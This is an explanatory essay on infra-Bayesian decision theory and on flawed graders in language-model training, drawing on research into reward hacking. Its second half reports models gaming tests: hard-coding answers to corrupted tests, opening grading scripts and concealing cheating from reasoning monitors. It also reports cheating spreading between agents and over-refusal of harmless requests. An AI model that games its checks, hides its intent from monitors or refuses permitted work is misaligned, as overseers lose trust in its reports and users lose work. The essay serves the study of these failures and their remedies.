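An agent that runs on a real computer cannot have the true world on its list of hypotheses, because the world contains the agent itself, along with people and machines at least as complicated. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism to handle this case. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel, writing as Diffractor, explains that the agent should try to learn properties of the world, such as "every other bit is a 0", and make no claim about the rest. A hypothesis is then the set of all environments that have a given property.

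Partial hypotheses would help the parcel robot that considered only lift failure rates of 10% and 50% when the true rate was 30%. Suppose it has three, which put the chance of failure on each call at 0–15%, 15–35% and 35–60%. The middle one is true, and would remain true if the rate drifted between 20% and 33% for reasons the robot can't model. The other two fit the data increasingly badly as the robot makes more calls. Under the middle hypothesis the rate is at most 35%, and the ramp becomes faster only at 40%, so the robot can rely on that hypothesis and take the lift.

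Infra-Bayesians work out what a hypothesis guarantees by imagining an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst environment the hypothesis allows. *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* (2023) gives the example of an agent guessing the bits of a sequence. Bit number n is 0 if a square number above 1 divides n, and 1 otherwise, so every fourth bit is 0. If the agent considers only complete descriptions of the sequence by finite-state machines, none of them is right, and the agent could do well under every one of them and still guess every bit of this sequence wrong.

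An infra-Bayesian agent can consider the hypothesis that every fourth bit is 0 and that Murphy chooses the others. In the long run it will get at least a quarter of the bits right. If some sequence with a 0 in every fourth place made it do worse, Murphy would produce that sequence, and the agent would fail under a hypothesis it is supposed to have learned.

The guarantee covers only the total. An agent that always guessed 1 would get about 61% of the bits right and every fourth bit wrong, so it would satisfy the guarantee without learning the pattern. *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* reports Kosoy's view that overall success matters more than which particular guesses are right.

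### Updating without abandoning the plan

A maximin agent that updates each model in its set by Bayes' rule may abandon a good plan halfway through. Diffractor illustrates this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, COPY, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

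Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is best, because it helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the expected reward of the whole game for each reply to heads.

| Reply when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent therefore plans to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent now considers only what it can still earn. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, so the worst case is 0 either way. The agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan, because it ignores that it would have earned more in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS if the coin had landed tails.

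Infra-Bayesian agents keep a record of that forgotten value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, represent each possibility by an affine measure (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight, and b is a fixed number of points. The affine measure gives a return f the value

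λE_μ[f] + b.

A set of affine measures is an infradistribution, and a policy's value is the lowest that any measure in the set gives it. When the agent makes an observation L, each measure changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)f)).

The first part keeps only the histories that fit the observation, without rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The second part adds to b what the agent would have earned on the histories it has ruled out.

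After the coin lands heads, both environments keep half of their probability. COPY has b = 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS has b = 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so its worst case is 0.5, as planned. The worst case for saying "heads" is 0.25. The agent then rescales the set so that a guaranteed return of 0 is worth 0 and a guaranteed return of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't change which reply is better.

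The agent learns from evidence because an observation shrinks the measures that gave it a low probability. A measure that gave the observation a probability of 1% keeps only 1% of its weight, so the agent's later choices hardly affect the value that measure assigns.

When the set contains a single affine measure, the update is Bayes' rule. Suppose μ is an average of several models, weighted by their prior probabilities. Keeping only the histories that fit the observation multiplies each model's weight by the observation's probability under that model, and rescaling makes the weights sum to one. Taking the minimum over a set with one member changes nothing, and b adds the same amount to the value of every remaining option, so the agent acts as a Bayesian would.

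Designers can therefore use both kinds of uncertainty in one agent. They can average some hypotheses with prior weights, and pool others without weights so that the agent judges each policy by the hypothesis in the pool under which it does worst.

### Regret bounds

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) worked out how fast an agent can learn partial hypotheses of this kind. In their framework, each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of outcome distributions. On every round, nature may pick any distribution in the true hypothesis's set, and its choice may depend on everything the agent has done so far. One of their examples is a household robot that can predict how objects will move but can only narrow down what people might do, partly because people react to its past behavior.

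They measure regret against the return that the best policy could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. For tasks with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove that some algorithm keeps total regret to about

H · √(S³AT),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The best previous bound grew with T^(2/3) instead of T^(1/2). A hundredfold increase in the number of episodes multiplies the old bound by about 22 and the new one by 10, so the regret per episode shrinks faster.

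The algorithm estimates what each action will produce, then chooses actions that either earn nearly as much as the best guarantee or reveal which hypotheses are false. Together, Appel and Kosoy's upper and lower bounds determine which sets of hypotheses an agent can learn with regret that grows more slowly than T raised to some power below 1, although the bounds do not match exactly.

An agent can have low regret by this measure and still miss a lot of reward. If the true hypothesis guarantees 5 points per episode and the agent earns 5, it has no regret, even if people in the building are cooperative and a bolder policy would have earned 9. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent eventually earns about as much as the highest guarantee among them. If its list included a true hypothesis about how cooperative people are, it could earn close to 9.

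The bounds require a correct partial model rather than a completely correct one. But every episode starts afresh, so the bounds do not cover mistakes with permanent consequences, which were Cohen and Hutter's main concern. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret proportional to √T.

### The first implementation

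In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. An infradistribution can contain infinitely many affine measures, but only its corners are needed to find the worst case, so the program stores just those. At each step it calculates the lower expectation of every policy on a list, follows the policy with the highest value and updates the corners. With a single measure, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four simple tests.

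The tests used bandits, problems in which the agent repeatedly pulls one of several levers, or "arms", and each arm gives a reward with some probability. In one test, the first arm gave a point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities could change before every pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4 points per pull. At worst, it averaged 0.3 points per pull less than it would have by pulling the first arm. A Bayesian agent whose prior favoured the first arm could average 0.5 less than it would have by pulling the second.

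Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the ranges do not determine, but it does not show that every reasonable prior does worse.

In another test, the agent could learn which of two arms gave a point 70% of the time and which gave one 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, each pull of the 70% arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to the two arrangements of the arms but treated whether the world was safe or risky as Knightian uncertainty. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward.

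| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling hardly helped the Bayesian with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5%.

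The regret figures imply that each run had 100 pulls and that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe. In the median risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled that arm once and then avoided it. In the median safe world, it chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100, so it missed almost all the reward it could have gained by learning which arm had the higher average reward.

The Bayesian's failure also depends on how wrong its prior was. Once it knows which arm gives more reward, and believes the world is risky with probability q, it values that arm at 0.7 − 10q and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the trap whenever q is above 4%. A designer who didn't know how common risky worlds were, and set q at 50%, would have built a Bayesian that was just as cautious.

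Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which it can take a closed box alone or take both the closed box and an open one. The open box always holds 1 dollar. The closed box holds 10 dollars if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking the closed box alone earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. The agent correctly took only the closed box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the test did not involve learning.

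All these problems are stateless, meaning an action affects the immediate reward but not the situation the agent faces next. The program could not handle the parcel robot's battery, position or load. It also works only with small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows in proportion to time. Appel and Kosoy's theory covers tasks with many steps, but nobody has yet turned it into a practical algorithm.

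### Whether the worst case is too cautious

One objection to infra-Bayesianism is that an agent that took every conceivable disaster seriously could not choose between plans, because any plan might end in disaster. Defenders reply that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis and can still give the hypotheses ordinary probabilities. Suppose the robot gives 95% to a normal building, where one route is worth 9 points and another 7, and 5% to the hypothesis that anything at all may happen. Under the second hypothesis, the worst case is 0 for both routes. Weighted by probability, the routes are worth 8.55 and 6.65 points, so the robot takes the first, as it would have if it had never considered disaster.

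But if the designer pools the two hypotheses without weights, both routes are worth 0, so the robot stays in its dock for a guaranteed 0.1 points. The agent's caution therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer weights.

Defenders also argue that planning for the worst case makes a guarantee possible. If the world satisfies one of the hypotheses, the agent's return cannot be lower than the worst case under that hypothesis. Planning for the best case would give no such guarantee. But planning for the worst case can also make an agent ignore weak evidence. If the porter usually delivers slightly more than half of the parcels, a robot that allows any rate from 20% to 90% will never act on that tendency. To do so, it would have to adopt a narrower hypothesis, which might be wrong.

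Choosing the set is like choosing a prior, and can affect behaviour even more. If the designer in the first bandit test had set the second arm's lowest payout probability to 0.25 instead of 0.4, the maximin agent would have switched to the first arm, whose lowest payout probability was 0.3. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would have lowered its estimate for the second arm from 0.6 to 0.525 and kept pulling it, because its estimate for the first arm was only 0.5. A maximin agent's decisions depend on the edges of the set, which are often the part the designer knows least about.

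The best reply is that a set, unlike a prior, only has to contain the truth, and that the designer can include broad hypotheses in case the narrow ones are false. But a hypothesis broad enough to be certainly true guarantees nothing. If the robot's only true hypothesis had been that the lift fails on 0 to 60% of calls, it would have gone back to the ramp. Prior weights also still determine how quickly the agent comes to rely on a true hypothesis, just as w determines how pessimistic Cohen and Hutter's agent must be.

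In 2023, *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* reported no strong results on how such agents perform in general environments, and expressed doubt that research on these guarantees would get much further. Appel and Kosoy's later bounds are a substantial advance, but they assume that the agent knows its reward function. An infra-Bayesian parcel robot that earned a point per scan would look for the policy with the highest guaranteed number of scans. That policy would probably be to scan the same parcel all day, since this depends on neither the lift nor the porter.

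## Flawed graders in the training of language models

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so companies that train language models use a grader, a system that scores each response. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a proxy reward, and the grader's mistakes shape what the model learns.

### Three kinds of grader

To train a learned reward model, developers show people pairs of responses, record which one they prefer, and adjust a neural network's scores r so that

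P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r(A) − r(B))})

fits the choices as well as possible. A lead of 1 point then means a 73% chance that people prefer the response, and a lead of 3 points means a 95% chance. This is the Boltzmann-rational model of human behaviour applied to two options, so the scores inherit that model's mistakes about people. If people tend to pick the longer or more confident of two answers, the network learns to reward length and confidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that the network has to compress the differing values of many people into a single number.

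Automatic tests are common in mathematics and programming. A checker compares the final answer with the correct one, or a set of unit tests runs the model's code on sample inputs. Flattery does not affect the score, but the tests cover only what their author thought of. A program can pass ten tests by storing the ten expected outputs, and a lucky guess with invented reasoning scores as well as a valid proof. A test can also be wrong and fail correct code.

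An AI judge is another language model that scores responses according to written instructions. It costs less than human labour and can read code or reasoning that a unit test does not check. But its scores only approximate human judgments, and the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's biases and blind spots.

### Over-optimising a learned reward model

Measuring the damage from a flawed reward model would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised against those models and tracked the gold score.

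They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, the gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly its errors take over. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most about log n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 148 responses gives the largest gain, 1 standard deviation of the gold score. Picking the best of 22,000 gives 0.75, about the same as picking the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000.

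Independent, normally distributed errors would not produce such a fall, so the reward models must have had errors of a more harmful kind.

Larger reward models and more data both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

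Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts are used as a substitute for true quality. The preference data still act as a proxy even without a reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of preference data allows a designer to optimise. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget K is at most

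σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even in the most favourable case, p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the limit set by the data only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. A tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, and a designer who goes further risks over-optimising.

Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-log rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in the best achievable gain when the labels had no noise, and about 95–96% when noise flipped a third of them. A straight line in M explained roughly half of the variation. But for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root. The preferences were still simulated, and the team selected or reweighted existing responses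 instead of training a language model.

### Ensembles and discounts for uncertainty

A designer can train several reward models and distrust a score that varies between them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this eliminated over-optimisation for best-of-n sampling and improved results by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, eliminating over-optimisation also required a suitable KL penalty. The "true" score again came from a gold model.

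Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining the scores are versions of one formula:

r̃ = −β log E[e^{−r/β}],

where E averages over the reward models. A very large β gives the mean score and a very small one gives the lowest. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Worst-case planning over a KL uncertainty set uses the same expression.

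Suppose three reward models score one answer 4, 4 and 1, and all three score another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 to 2.5. With β = 1, the first answer's combined score drops to 2.0, so the second answer ranks higher. But if all three models give 4 to a long, confident falsehood, its combined score is 4 for every value of β.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging cancels independent errors but leads to a biased policy if the members share a bias.

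Other methods lower the reward where a grader's score seems uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar responses during best-of-n selection, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives uncertain scores less weight during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but its experiments used gridworlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. Singha also assumes that the error in the reward grows with the measured uncertainty, but a shared bias can add error without adding measured uncertainty.

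Caution at one stage of training may also cause problems at the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data hacked their reward more when they continued training on their own responses.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Coding tasks let researchers measure cheating directly, because they can plant a test that can be passed only by cheating. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, gave the open model Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with corrupted tests. It cheated on 27% of them, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. It solved 75% of the same problems when the tests were sound.

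*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In tests designed to show whether a model seeks out its grader, the checkpoints searched for or opened grading scripts in up to a third of samples.

These rates come from tests built to make cheating possible and visible, so they do not show how often models cheat in everyday use. There is less evidence from ordinary training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of attention to a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned. The more deliberate kinds of cheating require such attention, though it is not itself cheating. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026)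 collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, mostly from researchers who were pursuing other goals at the time. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game because these made it look successful. Such accounts show that exploits arise without anyone staging them, but not how often.

### What training on a flawed grader teaches

A model that learns an exploit may learn only that exploit, or it may learn to work out what its grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-seeking can occur without reward hacking. A model might consider hard-coding the answers to some tests, decide that a grader would probably notice, and write honest code instead. Its behaviour is fine in this case, but may change once the model believes that nobody is checking.

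A reward-seeking model and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made the grader's rewards conflict with the developers' intentions. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Including both preferences matters because a model that learned only what the grader rewards might reasonably infer that users want the same thing.

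Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Documents: grader rewards completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late snapshot's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more often, though the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and European law, the results changed much less.

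The training run was real, but the beliefs and the promise task were artificial, and the released o3 also had safety training. The result may also not carry over to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the measurement on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning on automatic tests, and did not find the effect. This single course project does not refute the o3 measurements, but it suggests that training on automatic tests does not always produce reward-seeking.

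Training a model to cheat seems to make it shift its behaviour more strongly towards a grader's supposed preference. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The effects can reach behaviour unrelated to tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, and related work found that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those used in training. They explain this by saying that the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. Meek and colleagues found a hint of the same connection inside Qwen3.5-27B. When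 they shifted its internal activity in the direction associated with reward hacking, the protagonists of its short stories lied more often.

Researchers do not yet know why reinforcement learning favours some habits over others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

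A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update that reinforces a habit multiplies its odds by 1.01. In a single environment, the odds of a trick that works only there and of a general habit of working out what the grader will reward could each grow by a factor of about 21,000. If the updates are split evenly over ten environments that each reward a different trick, each trick gets only 100 updates and its odds grow by a factor of 2.7. The general habit is rewarded in all ten, so its odds still grow by a factor of 21,000, and it could overtake the tricks even if it started out thousands of times rarer. Varying the training environments is a standard way to reduce narrow habits, but it offers little protection against a habit that is rewarded in every environment.

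Penalising a model for cheating can lead it to hide the cheating. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when the reward included a monitor's assessment of a model's written reasoning, strong optimisation produced agents that still cheated but no longer wrote down their intention to do so. Vaid (2026) reports in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that Mitrani Hadida and colleagues have since found that penalising only a model's final actions can also lead to concealment, and that the concealed cheating carries over to new tasks.

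### Cheating that spreads between agents

A flawed test can spread cheating even without training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built from released models with fixed weights. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, and their instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

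Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid found that the cause was a sentence telling the teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Of the single agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

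After the first round, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The rows below come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the record contained | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat submitted to an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

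The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who saw a cheat copied the idea. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why changing the label alone changed their behaviour so much. They can also learn from the record how to pass a test that every correct program fails, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats. A team that uses a strict reviewer may therefore also need to keep rejected work out of its shared records.

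In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The evidence on whether cheating carries over to new work is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. But the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, and in the networks every agent followed the rule on the second problem.

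Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, especially early on. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record included an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

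### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to repair the grader by correcting faulty tests or collecting more preference data. But someone has to find the faulty tests first, and Aouad and colleagues' results imply that more data brings slowly diminishing gains. Telling the model about a fault is less reliable than fixing it. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for gpt-4.1 but only from 95% to 81% for gpt-5.6-luna.

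Inoculation prompting changes the instructions during training and leaves the grader as it is. If a prompt asks for code that does the job, but the reward goes to code that only passes the tests, the model learns to disregard its instructions. If the prompt says that passing the tests is all that matters, writing the same code follows the instructions. The exploit still earns reward, but the model has less reason to learn that reward comes from defying people. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation. It also depends on the model behaving differently once the prompt no longer permits the exploit. Vaid's agents show the danger of leaving a similar permission in place, since one sentence about acceptance was enough to start them cheating.

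Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to remove the flaw after training. They compare the trained model with the original and infer what reward would explain the change:

R(response) = log [P_trained(response) / P_original(response)] + a constant for each prompt.

A response that training made 7.4 times as likely thus scores 2 points more than one whose probability stayed the same. This is inverse reinforcement learning applied to a language model instead of a person. Its assumption about behavior is better justified than most models of people, because training with a KL penalty optimizes toward a policy of this form.

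Beigi and colleagues then split the inferred reward into features, such as restating the question or adding needless caveats. They flag any feature whose contribution on known examples of hacking is more than two standard deviations above normal, and retrain the model with those features penalised. In a simulated test, this raised the true score from 3.52 to 4.38. In a test of excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking, so it cannot find an exploit that nobody has recognised.

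Meek and colleagues intervened while the model was running. They looked for a direction in its internal activations that separates passages where it commits to a cheat from passages where it declines to. One method, activation capping, subtracts any activity along that direction above a threshold. With a threshold of 2, a value of 5 becomes 2 and a value of 1.5 doesn't change. They also trained a vector to make honest continuations more likely and added it at every step of the model's reasoning. This eliminated cheating in their test and raised the share of uncorrupted problems solved from 75% to 82%.

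| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Gap between proxy and true score | 1.86 | 1.42 |
| Inferring and penalising the hacked part of the reward | Gap between proxy and true score | 1.86 | 0.41 |
| Written rules against reward hacking in the prompt | Corrupted tasks on which the model cheated | 27% | 2% |
| Activation capping | Corrupted tasks on which the model cheated | 27% | 3% or less |
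| Adding the trained vector | Corrupted tasks on which the model cheated | 27% | 0% |

The first two rows come from Beigi and colleagues' work with Llama-2-7B, an old and small model, and the other three from Meek and colleagues' work with Qwen3.5-27B. All five come from settings built for testing, and the two measures are not comparable. Written rules did nearly as well as the best vector with far fewer resources, but Meek and colleagues expect them to work less well in long tasks and found that adversarial prompts may undo most of the benefit. Steering avoids some of these weaknesses, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model learned from the flawed grader remains when steering is switched off.
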